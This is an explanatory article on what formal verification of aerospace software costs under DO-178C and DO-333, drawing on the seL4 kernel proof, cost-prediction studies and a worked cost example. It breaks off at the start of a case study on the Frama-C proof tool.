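# The cost of formal verification in aerospace software, and of keeping it valid

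## What is formal verification, and what must aircraft software show before it flies?

Formal verification shows, by mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis, that a program or design meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. Testing, the usual alternative, runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof covers every possible input, which testing can rarely do. A function that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years to finish.

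Research on such proofs dates from the 1960s. Aerospace has used them for decades, though mostly on selected components and properties, and developers still rely heavily on reviews and tests, which are also expensive. Wiels, Delmas and colleagues (2012) report in *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* that verification and validation account for more than half the cost of developing critical software. In avionics projects, verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). To judge the cost of a proof, one therefore needs to know what other evidence it replaces, and in civil aviation a single document largely determines what evidence is required.

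### One requirement, from the aircraft to the machine code

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in December 2011, sets objectives for aircraft software. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. Developers show how they met each objective, but DO-178C does not prescribe how they write the software. Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents, each more detailed than the one before.

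Suppose, to take an invented case, that a flight computer moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The chain might run like this:

- System requirement: the computer never commands more than 20 degrees of elevator in either direction.
- High-level requirement: in every operating mode, the software outputs an elevator command between −20 and +20 degrees.
- Low-level requirement: the function *limit* takes a requested angle *r*. It returns 20 if *r* is above 20, −20 if *r* is below −20, and *r* itself if *r* lies between them.
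- Source code: a C function that tests whether *r* > 20, then whether *r* < −20, and returns *r* if both tests fail.
- Object code: the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the C function, and that the processor in the aircraft runs.

Alongside the low-level requirements the developer also writes a software architecture, which lays out the components and how they connect.

DO-178C recognises three ways of checking this chain. A review is a qualitative judgement by a person, an analysis is a check that someone else could repeat with the same result, and a test executes the program. Reviews and analyses are used for everything above the object code. They establish whether the high-level requirement preserves the 20-degree limit, whether every low-level requirement traces back to a high-level one, and whether the C function complies with the low-level requirement. They also establish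 whether the target computer, meaning the processor and board in the aircraft, can represent these angles accurately enough.

Testing begins once there is object code to run. The developer derives the tests from the requirements and runs both normal cases, such as a request for 10 degrees, and robustness cases, such as a request for 500. In the traditional process that Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, these tests run on the target hardware or something very similar, so they check for errors from the compiler as well as the programmer.

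Of the 32 objectives of DO-178B, the 1992 edition, that Wiels and colleagues number in a diagram, 20 concern documents that come before the code. The diagram has seven objectives for high-level requirements, thirteen for the architecture and low-level requirements, seven for source code and its integration, and five for the executable.

Another group of objectives concerns whether the developer has verified enough. Requirements-based coverage means that every requirement has tests. Structural coverage means that those tests together exercise the structure of the code. The most critical software must meet a structural measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

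### Software levels

The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, a grade from A to E that engineers also call the design assurance level. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines what could happen if a function failed or misbehaved, and the worst consequence sets the level. The table combines the failure categories, tolerable failure rates and counts of DO-178B objectives from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011).

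| Software level | Worst failure condition | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | – | none |

DO-178C raised the total to 71 objectives at level A, 43 of them on verification, according to *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. Fewer objectives apply at each lower level, and none at E. Part of the increase comes from counting duties that DO-178B implied but did not list as objectives. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, includes these "hidden objectives" among the topics of the revision, and one of them is a duty to verify code that the compiler adds. In the DO-178B counts, the steep drop comes between levels C and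 D. Levels A and B differ by only one objective, though level A also requires people independent of the development team to do more of the checking.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a calculation for a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type. If each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions. For none of them to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

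Rushby points out that the failure conditions come with rates while the objectives concern only correctness, and that it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. This applies to proof as much as to testing, since proving that *limit* meets its specification does not give a number of failures per hour.

### Three families of proof

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333, that lets formal verification replace some reviews, analyses and tests. It covers three families of method: deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation. Each method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.

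Deductive proof uses the program and a contract for each function. The contract has a precondition, which constrains the inputs, and a postcondition, which constrains the result. For *limit*, the postcondition could be −20 ≤ result ≤ 20. The tool works backward from the postcondition along each path through the code and computes the condition that would guarantee it. On the path that returns 20, the condition is −20 ≤ 20 ≤ 20, which is trivially true, as is the matching condition on the path that returns −20. On the last path, the tool must prove −20 ≤ *r* ≤ 20, given that the tests *r* > 20 and *r* < −20 have both failed. This follows immediately if *r* is an ordinary number.

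Floating-point arithmetic, however, has a special value, "not a number", produced by operations such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false, so *limit* passes it unchanged to the elevator. Three tests, with *r* at 30, −30 and 0, exercise every line and branch of the function but do not reveal this error. A proof tool that models floating-point arithmetic faithfully cannot complete the proof for the last path. The engineer must then either repair the code or add a precondition that *r* is a number. That precondition is an assumption, which the proof takes as given and somebody must establish by other means.

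The postcondition is also flawed, because a function that always returned zero would satisfy it. A better contract adds that the result equals *r* whenever *r* is within limits. No prover can supply that addition, because it comes from knowing what the function is for. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), by Brown, Delseny and colleagues from the group drafting DO-333, therefore calls for people to show, by review or analysis, that the formal statement faithfully represents the informal requirement.

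Deductive proof generally requires more work from its users than the other two families do. Users write the contracts, and Souyris and colleagues note that they usually have to help with the proving step too. But deductive proof can establish almost any property that can be stated, including full functional correctness. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a program can usually check a finished proof easily.

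Model checking explores every behaviour of a formal model of the system to check whether a given property holds. It suits questions about modes and sequences, such as whether any series of button presses and sensor failures can lead the software to a state in which the elevator command bypasses *limit*. If one can, the tool produces a counterexample, which is the exact series of steps that leads there. The search is automatic, but people have to build the model, state the property and interpret the counterexamples. Wiels and colleagues found that interpreting counterexamples took a lot of time when they applied model checking to design models. The technical obstacle is the number of states. Each additional independent on/off variable doubles it, so thirty of them give about a billion combinations, and a large model can have more states than the tool can explore.

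Abstract interpretation analyzes a program by replacing exact values with safe approximations, such as intervals. If *r* is between −100 and 100, the three paths through *limit* give 20, −20 and the interval from −20 to 20. Combined, these give the interval from −20 to 20, so the analysis establishes the limit without a contract from the user. Engineers typically use it to show that a program is free of runtime errors such as overflow or division by zero. It also gives upper bounds on memory use and on worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of code can take on a given processor.

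An analysis that approximates can raise false alarms. If a program subtracts a variable from itself, the answer is always zero. But if the variable lies between −20 and 20, an analysis that tracks only intervals computes a range of −40 to 40 and may warn of an error that cannot occur. People have to sort out such warnings or specialise the tool so that few arise. Souyris and colleagues report that Astrée, an analyser specialised for one family of control programs, handled 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms, a result that holds for programs within that family.

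The three families are easiest to compare on a common problem. *DO-333 Case Studies*, a report for NASA by Cofer and Miller, applies each to a dual-channel flight guidance system and describes the evidence each would contribute under DO-178C. Cofer and Miller offer this as an illustration, well short of a complete certification effort.

### What takes the place of structural coverage

Structural coverage analysis identifies code that no test reaches. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. A proof does not run the code, so there is no coverage to measure, but the same defects remain possible. DO-333 therefore sets four alternative activities, which Moy and Ledinot label cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous.

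Coverage means that every requirement is verified and that the developer has identified and justified every assumption. For *limit*, someone must show that the code that calls it can never pass it a "not a number" value.

Requirements are complete when they specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. The low-level requirement for *limit* is incomplete because its three cases leave one possible input without an output. A completeness check finds gaps only in the cases that someone wrote down. If the elevator limit should shrink at high speed and nobody thought of that, no formal method will detect the omission. In the 2010 draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis.

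Checking dataflow means showing that the outputs depend only on the inputs they should. If the elevator command varied with cabin temperature, either a requirement would be missing or the code would be wrong.

Extraneous code is code that corresponds to no requirement, including code that can never run. To find it, DO-333, though a supplement on formal methods, calls for review or for analysis other than formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that any practical tool would miss some instances, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. So a person reads the source code to look for it.

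When a proof concerns source code, the developer must also show that the proved properties still hold after compilation, because the aircraft runs object code. Qualifying the compiler takes so much effort that developers rarely do it, according to Moy and Ledinot. Instead, they mostly examine the compiler's output and restrict the language features and compiler options they use. At Level A, they must also verify any extra code that the compiler introduces, according to Rapita Systems. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the main way of verifying the executable, with proof replacing it for particular properties.

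### Trusting the tools, and sharing a computer

A proof tool is itself a program and may have bugs. If its output replaces a check that DO-178C requires, the developer must qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted for that use. A companion document, DO-330, sets out the work at five levels, of which 1 is the most demanding. A table in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US regulator, the FAA, assigns level 1 to development tools for Level A software, such as code generators, and only level 4 or 5 to verification tools. The gap makes sense because a faulty code generator can put an error into the aircraft, while a faulty prover can only miss one that is already there.

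Qualifying a tool at level 4 or 5 still takes real work, and developers of proof tools have had limited practice at it. Between 2014 and 2016, NASA paid the avionics company Rockwell Collins to simulate the qualification of a model checker, Kind 2, so that applicants and authorities would have an example to study.

Modern aircraft run many programs on one computer, and partitioning isolates them so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. Without it, a Level D maintenance log could overwrite the memory of a Level A flight control program, and the developer would have to treat both as Level A. DO-178C makes partition integrity an objective for the software architecture. Its wording is stricter than that of DO-178B, which asked developers to ensure that breaches of partitioning "are prevented or isolated". Pothon explains that the committee deleted "or isolated" because it made a breach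 sound acceptable.

### Valid proofs, acceptable evidence and certified aircraft

People often confuse three claims: that a proof is valid, that an authority accepts it as evidence, and that an aircraft has its certificate. A proof is valid if its conclusion follows logically from the model, the specification and the assumptions, and a computer can check this. A valid proof about *limit* may still rest on a false assumption about *r*.

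Acceptance is a regulator's judgement about a particular project. The applicant sets out in a plan which objectives the proof will satisfy and how, and the authority typically examines the work at four reviews, covering planning, development, verification and final certification. The authority can reject a valid proof if it came from an unqualified tool or if nobody justified its assumptions. A project can also satisfy DO-178C without any proofs. DO-178C itself is not compulsory, and the FAA describes it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. The matching document from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D* (2017), also permits alternatives if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves them.

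Certification is a regulator's approval of an aircraft or its equipment, based on evidence that includes software verification. Regulators approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as Rushby explains, or as part of equipment that meets a published standard. "Certified software" therefore means software that was approved as part of a particular product.

None of the three guarantees that the requirements were right. In *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, a 2016 study for the FAA, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues argue that testing and formal methods mainly show that code is consistent with its requirements. They cite Rushby's remark at a 2013 NASA workshop that every commercial avionics software incident reported up to then came from components that met their requirements, but the requirements were wrong for the system around them.

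## How much does a formal proof of software cost?

The best-documented costs come from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the processor, so a fault in it can damage any program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could, including nearly all device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. The remaining code mainly keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate, much as partitioning does in an aircraft computer. Boeing has flown seL4 in the mission computer of an autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017).

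A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed the first proof in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof had about 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program people use to write proofs and check every step). Writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and verifying it took between 11 and 25, depending on what one counts.

### What the team proved

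*seL4* (2010), by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, sets out the three descriptions of the kernel that the proof links. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, defines what each operation does but leaves some choices open. For example, it lets the kernel pick any ready program thread to run next. The executable specification requires the kernel to search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first ready thread. A tool translated its 13,000 lines from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The third description, the C code, does the same job with pointers and arrays for speed.

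The first step of the proof shows that the executable specification allows only behavior that the abstract specification allows. The second step shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows. Together, the two steps show that the C code always behaves as the abstract specification allows.

The team proves each step one operation at a time. For each operation, they must show that if the detailed and abstract versions start in matching states, then whatever state the detailed operation reaches, the abstract operation could have reached a matching state. Once this holds for every operation, it holds for any sequence of them.

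Most of these arguments need extra facts, called invariants, which must be true whenever an operation starts. For example, the kernel keeps its ready threads in lists where each entry points both forward and backward, and removing a thread works only if every backward pointer leads to the right neighbour. The team needed about 80 invariants for the executable specification alone, and had to prove that no kernel operation breaks any of them.

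The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C code. The team assumed that the remaining 1,200 lines, which start the machine up, were correct, along with the assembly code, the compiler and the hardware.

### Why the published totals differ

Klein and colleagues estimate that the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Proofs about seL4 itself took 11, and about 9 went into proof tools, libraries and a formal framework for reasoning about C, which other projects could reuse.

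Two sources describe the 25 person-years differently. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010) describes them as the total verification effort, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, and attributes about 12 person-years to the kernel proof. The group's web page, *Proof Statistics*, says the 25 cover design, documentation, implementation and verification. Both may refer to the same total. The prototype took 24 person-months and the C code 2, which gives the 2.2 person-years for the kernel, and the abstract specification took another 4 person-months. Adding these 30 person-months to the 20 person-years of proof gives 22.5 person-years, and the dropped work could account for the rest.

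The length of the proof causes similar confusion. The 200,000 lines include libraries and proofs that a program generated. The two main steps have 110,000 and 55,000 lines, or 165,000 in all. Gernot Heiser, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that other researchers keep quoting 20 person-years and 200,000 lines as the cost of verifying the kernel. He gives 11 person-years and 165,000 handwritten lines. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites 200,000 "hand-authored" lines and 25 to 30 person-years, and the group's own page also calls all 200,000 lines manually written.

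The rates in the table are the totals divided by the 7,500 lines that the proof covers. They are based on an assumed cost of $250,000 per person-year, including overheads.

| Scope | Person-years | Verified lines of C per person-year | Cost per verified line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of seL4 alone | 11 | 680 | $370 |
| Proof, tools and libraries | 20 | 375 | $670 |
| Whole project | 25 | 300 | $830 |
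| Team's estimate for a similar kernel, proof only | 6 | 1,250 | $200 |

The salary assumption affects the cost as much as the scope does. At $125,000 per person-year, every cost in the last column halves. Klein calculates $700 a line for the 25 person-years and just under $350 for the 12. He does not state a salary, but his figures imply roughly $250,000 if he divided by all 8,700 lines.

The proof has 22 handwritten lines for each verified line of C. The team produced about 15,000 lines of finished proof per person-year, or nearly 70 per working day, so the proof was expensive because it was long, not because each line was slow to write.

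The 6 person-years in the last row are a forecast for verifying a new kernel of the same kind by the same methods. Designing and writing the kernel would bring the total to 8. Klein's forecast for the same team and a similar code base is 8 to 10 person-years, or about $230 a line, and Trustworthy Systems expects under 10 person-years for everything. The people who made these forecasts had just spent years building the tools and learning to use them, so a company without Isabelle specialists would probably pay more. The forecasts also date from well before AI systems could write such proofs.

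### Where the effort went

The 20 person-years divide roughly as follows:

- Tools, libraries and the framework for C: 9 person-years.
- Finding and proving invariants: 6.4.
- Proving that the C code matches the executable specification: 3.
- Proving that the executable specification matches the abstract one: 1.6.

Klein and colleagues report that the first step took 8 person-years and that 80% of this went into invariants, which gives the figures of 6.4 and 1.6. An invariant takes a lot of work to prove because it concerns the whole kernel. A programmer who adds a list has to think about the few functions that use it, but whoever proves that the list stays well formed must also show that no other function that writes to memory can damage it. This is especially laborious in a microkernel, because nearly everything that remains in it depends on everything else.

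Writing the abstract specification took only four person-months, but the first step of the proof then led to some 300 changes in it and 200 in the executable specification. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input. So a good part of the work of getting the specification right is counted as proof effort.

The remaining changes made the proof easier. The team could ask the kernel's designers to rearrange code, which Klein and colleagues call essential to finishing on time. The designers had also planned for proof from the start. The kernel ran on one processor and kept interrupts off during most of its own execution, and the programmers avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as calls through function pointers. A supplier trying to verify an existing flight program that it could not change would have none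 of these advantages.

The second step, down to the C code, was cheaper and found different errors. Testing, early use and static analysis also caught 16 of the 160 bugs in the C code. Most of the 160 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, though many could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The programmers had worked from a very detailed specification, and the proof found no deeper algorithmic errors at this level.

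The breakdown has no entry for reviewing the assumptions, though an aircraft regulator would want such a review. Klein explains that because Isabelle checks the proof, people need to examine only the abstract specification with its properties and the formal model of the C language. The model of C does not depend on the particular program, so several projects could share the work of validating it. The specification needs a new review each time, as does any informal argument, such as the one the team made for part of the kernel's handling of its own memory.

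### What predicts the effort

A project leader needs an estimate before the work starts. The seL4 team searched its own records for quantities that could be used to make one, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems* summarises three studies.

Mark Staples and colleagues studied proof productivity by dividing the seL4 proof into six parts, adding three specifications, and comparing the length of each with the person-weeks it had taken. A straight line fitted well, with an R² of 0.91, meaning that length accounted for 91% of the variation in effort. They also analyzed 24 individual contributions to the proofs and a specification, comparing the number of lines each person had changed in the project's archive with the effort they reported. The fit was again linear, with an R² of 0.93, but the slope was quite different. These results suggest that twice as much proof takes about twice as much work. This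 is little help at the start of a project, when nobody knows how long the proof will be.

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) looked for something that predicts the length of a proof. They examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 work and two other large software proofs in a public archive. For each lemma, they counted the distinct definitions in its statement and all the lines needed to prove it. Within each of the six projects, proof length grew with the square of statement size, so a statement with twice as many definitions needed about four times as much proof. For the seL4 invariants, the R² was 0.94.

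People often state a lemma in more detail than its proof requires, so the researchers measured the statements without any definitions that the proof never used. In most of the projects, the relation was much weaker with the statements as written. Unused definitions are easy to identify once the proof exists, but at the start of a project an engineer can only guess which ones the proof won't need. The multiplier also varied widely from project to project. When Blanchette and colleagues later tried the method on about 200 entries in the public archive, the relation held, with an R² above 0.7, for only about 50 of them. Most of the best fits were software proofs, which is encouraging for this purpose, though the relation is far from general.

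The remaining study compared the length of the specification for each operation that seL4 offers to programs with the length of the code behind it. The relationship was linear, with correlations above 0.9. Function points, a standard way of sizing software from its requirements, had almost no relation to code length, with a correlation of 0.19.

Combined, the three results suggest that doubling the code would double the specification, which would quadruple the proof and therefore the effort. The team is cautious about combining them because the studies measured different things. In particular, nobody has shown that the number of definitions in a lemma tracks the length of a whole specification.

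Heiser makes that inference anyway, as a rough guide, and his figures can be used to check it. He compiled the sizes of several verified systems, given here in thousands of lines. In "interactive" systems, people guide the proof using a tool such as Isabelle, while in "automatic" ones a solver searches for it.

| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof lines per code line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
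| seL4 | Interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 |
| CertiKOS | Interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 |
| SeKVM | Interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 |
| Ironclad | Automatic | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 |

If proof length grows with the square of specification length, scaling down from seL4 gives about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, close to the actual 24,000. The same calculation gives about 13,000 lines for CertiKOS, only a seventh of the actual length. With so few systems to compare, the square rule is at best tentative.

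Heiser's main complaint is about the last column, which researchers often use to compare the efficiency of their methods. He calls the ratio meaningless because it ignores how strong the specification is. For example, a proof about a function that sorts numbers could show only that the output has the right length and is in order, but a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy that. The proof could also show that every number in the output occurs in the input, but sorting 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would still pass. Full correctness requires each number to appear equally often in both lists. The proof gets longer at each step, although the code is the same. The same objection applies to cost per line, including the seL4 figures above, which are for full functional correctness. A proof that the code never divides by zero should cost far less.

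If effort does grow with the square of the specification's size, splitting a system into independent parts should reduce the total effort. Four equal parts would each take a sixteenth of the original effort, or a quarter in total. Heiser admits that this is much too simple, since the specifications of the parts add up to more than the original and someone must prove that the parts work together. He also doubts that anyone could split seL4 this way. Klein expects application programs to be better candidates because they have clearer internal boundaries than a microkernel.

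### What conventional assurance costs

The cost of conventional high-assurance software is not well known, which makes all this harder to judge. The figures people usually quote for it are based on much weaker evidence than the seL4 totals, which at least come from the team that did the work.

Moy and Ledinot report that avionics projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development, a ratio they took from a call for research proposals that NASA issued in 2011. NASA writes such a call to explain why a problem deserves funding, and it is not a study of project accounts. Seven is also the top of a range. Wiels and colleagues put verification at "more than half" of development, which requires a ratio of only a little over one to one.

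On the same scale, the seL4 proof cost 5 times as much as writing the kernel, or 9 times with the tools and libraries. That is not very different from the highest claim for ordinary avionics, but the avionics ratio includes the work DO-178C requires on requirements and object code. The seL4 proof began with a specification and stopped at the C source, so an aircraft maker who bought such a proof would still have to pay for some of that other work.

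Klein prefers a comparison with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. It has seven levels, and at the higher ones developers must prove properties of the design, then use tests and inspection to connect the design to the code. He quotes a cost of $1,000 per line for level 6, nearly three times his figure for the seL4 proof. Trustworthy Systems uses the same number, which it calls an "industry rule of thumb", to estimate a cost of $8.7 million for a kernel the size of seL4. Neither supports the number with project data, and both have an interest in seL4 comparing well.

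Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair. A Common Criteria evaluation mostly concerns security properties, while his team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires. The $1,000 also pays for a whole certification process, not just verification. He replies that verification is the most expensive part, and that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property. Both replies seem reasonable, but they do not establish a saving of two thirds. They suggest only that code-level proof may not cost more than evaluation at the highest levels.

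Jackson and colleagues put the cost of NASA flight software at more than $1,000 per line, compared with $10 to $50 for conventional software. They repeat these numbers from an earlier publication and do not say which missions or years the figures cover. The figures include all development costs, so a comparison with seL4 must include the cost of writing it as well as proving it. At $250,000 per person-year, seL4's 26 person-months of design and coding cost about $60 per line. Adding the proof brings the total to roughly $430 per verified line, or $730 including the tools.

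Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, cites a much smaller estimate from another author. Software at safety integrity level 3, on a four-level industrial scale, takes about 1.7 times the effort of a product with no safety role. This figure comes from COCOMO, a formula that predicts effort from a program's size and character, not from measurements of finished projects. The NASA comparison gives a factor of 20 or more, but assurance cannot account for the whole gap, because flight software differs from ordinary software in much more than the rigour of its checking.

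The baseline also explains a discrepancy in the seL4 team's own comparisons. In 2010, Klein and colleagues wrote that a verified kernel would cost only twice as much as an ordinary one, but in 2017 they put the factor at about five. The earlier factor compares a forecast of 8 person-years for repeating the project with an estimate of 4 person-years for an unverified kernel, which came from SLOCCount, a program that estimates effort from line counts. If the forecast is replaced with the 22.5 person-years that the team reported for the kernel, its specification and the proof, the factor is 5.6. A figure near five therefore reflects the actual effort better than two, which is best treated as a target.

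These comparisons also stop at the first release, while aircraft software stays in service for decades. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites the software analyst Herb Krasner's estimate that finding and fixing bugs takes almost half of all spending on a large system over 25 years. That estimate covers large systems in general, and aircraft software is checked far more before release, so it may have fewer bugs to fix later. Comparing only initial costs makes a proof look too expensive to the extent that the proof prevents later repairs, though the proof also needs upkeep whenever the software changes.

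## Why do aircraft makers prove only some components?

Proving a component makes economic sense if specifying it, proving it and maintaining the proof cost less than the testing the proof replaces plus the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the probability that an error survives every other check and causes damage, multiplied by the cost of the damage. Both the testing and the expected harm depend heavily on the software level, so a proof can be worth its cost in one part of an aircraft but not in another.

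Testing is the easiest of these to estimate. In *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, Sun, Brain and colleagues (2017) estimate from experience that testing one function against its low-level requirements takes two days, including debugging and review. They calculate that a project with 250,000 lines of code, at 25 lines per function, needs 50 person-years of this work. Their figures imply more, since 10,000 functions at two days each take 20,000 days, or about 90 person-years of 220 working days.

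Proving an entire flight program to the standard of seL4 would be expensive. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker of that name, puts the cost of level A software at about $100 per line, with engineers completing 3 to 12 lines a day. The seL4 proof alone cost about $370 per line, so adding a proof at that rate would more than quadruple the cost of level A software, before any savings on testing. It would add only about a third to the $1,000 per line that Jackson and colleagues quote for NASA flight software.

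### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except the two days per function. Suppose two components each have 1,000 lines of code in 40 functions, and an engineer's day costs $1,000. One component is level A and moves the elevator. The other is level D and records faults for mechanics to read later. Each would take 200 days to specify, prove and keep proved.

For the flight-control component, the proof replaces 80 days of testing and 40 days of keeping the tests up to date. Suppose there is also a 1 in 2,000 chance that testing misses a coding error that causes a $500 million accident, and that the proof halves this chance. The proof then also reduces expected accident costs by $125,000.

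For the maintenance component, DO-178C requires tests only against the high-level requirements, so a proof of the individual functions replaces no required testing. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of an error that costs $100,000 in delays and repairs, a proof that halves that chance saves $2,500 on average.

| | Level A flight control | Level D maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | $60,000 | $60,000 |
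| Proving | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Maintaining the proof | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Testing replaced | $120,000 | $0 |
| Expected harm prevented | $125,000 | $2,500 |
| Net benefit of proof | $45,000 | −$197,500 |

At level D, the proof would lose money even if it cost 90% less. The level A result depends heavily on the estimated chance of an accident. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the proof prevents only $25,000 of harm and loses $55,000 overall, and nobody can measure such small probabilities well. Rushby's remark that the reported incidents came from wrong requirements also suggests that few dangerous coding errors get past conventional verification. The testing that a proof replaces therefore gives a manager a stronger argument for it than the accidents it might prevent.

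Practitioners seem to choose by criticality. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people with experience of deductive proof in many fields and analyzed 29 of the interviews. Of those 29 people, 22 named criticality as a key criterion for deciding when proof is useful. Eight mentioned how widely the code is used. A proof of widely used code benefits more people.

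### Making the critical part smaller

Partitioning reduces the amount of code that must meet level A, the highest level. Suppose 5,000 lines of flight control share a computer with 95,000 lines of maintenance software. Without partitioning, all 100,000 lines must meet level A. With a 10,000-line partitioning kernel, only the kernel and the flight control code must meet it, a total of 15,000 lines. The manufacturer can also use the kernel in other aircraft and spread the cost of proving it over all of them.

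AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes passages of DO-178C saying that a partitioned component must not alter another's code, data, inputs or outputs, and may use shared processor resources only during its scheduled time. These rules are good candidates for proof because they are short and general. They stay the same however complicated the programs inside the partitions become.

The avionics company Rockwell Collins built partitioning into the AAMP7G microprocessor and proved that the partitioning works. Miller describes the central theorem in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*. Whenever the processor takes a step, the new contents of any segment of memory depend only on segments that its partition is allowed to use. The team proved this for an abstract model, then proved that a detailed model of the processor's microcode, its lowest-level built-in program,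 implements the abstract one. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency checked the detailed model against the real microcode line by line.

In 2005 the processor received a certificate to handle unclassified and top-secret data at the same time, and Rockwell Collins used it in several security products. Miller thinks the processor's formal verification was probably the company's most expensive, but also one of its most important, because so many later products relied on it.

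Isolation does not make the program inside a partition correct, so flight-control software can still compute the wrong elevator angle. It also does not protect against bad data sent through a permitted channel. If the flight-control program reads the aircraft's weight from the maintenance program, it can receive a wrong weight even when the partitioning works. The designer must then have the receiver check the value or raise the sender's assurance level. The fixed time slots used for isolation can also waste processor capacity when a program finishes early, and an urgent task may have to wait for its turn. An error in the kernel can affect every partition.

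Proving only part of a system creates a similar difficulty where proved code meets unproved code. Eight of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed described trouble connecting the two, because unproved code can call proved code in ways that violate the proof's assumptions.

### Choosing which properties to prove

Engineers choose which properties to prove, as well as which components, and they prove the absence of run-time errors far more often than full functional behavior. The main reason is that a division by zero is an error in any program, so a toolmaker can define the property once for all customers. To prove what a function does, engineers must write a specification for that function. Certification is another reason to look for run-time errors. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, points out that DO-178C lists them, along with stack usage and worst-case execution time, among the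 things developers must check in source code.

Airbus engineers run this kind of analysis on C code and decide for each function whether to verify its behavior by proof or by testing. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes this approach and calls completely formal development "not quite tractable" for most avionics software.

The effort required for functional proofs varies greatly. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) covers 32 systems. SHOLIS, which supports helicopter operations on ships, had 27,000 lines of code and took 19 person-years, or about 1,400 lines per person-year. The corresponding work on the Eurofighter Typhoon covered 35,000 lines in 1.5 person-years, or about 23,000 lines per person-year. The paper lists functional correctness as a proved property of both, but the SHOLIS team also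 proved security properties and limits on time and memory. The two projects used different tools and may have counted effort differently, so the sixteenfold gap cannot be attributed to the extra properties alone.

Proving even a weak property can require a lot of annotation. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a version of the proof tool Frama-C at the defense company BAE Systems. Proving that a loop adding the numbers from 0 to 9 gives a positive result took seven lines of annotation for five lines of code. Some of those lines were needed only to prove that the loop ends, which is obvious to any programmer.

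### Proof on a real avionics project

ESG, a medium-sized company in Munich, tried Frama-C on software it had developed for a military helicopter. The software, which is level D, controls a sensor in a system that assists the pilot. The German military authority had accepted the software in 2014. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (Dordowsky, 2015) reports the results for four C functions that monitor the sensor's temperature. The functions average the readings of two thermometers and report an error if the readings disagree more than a few times in a row.

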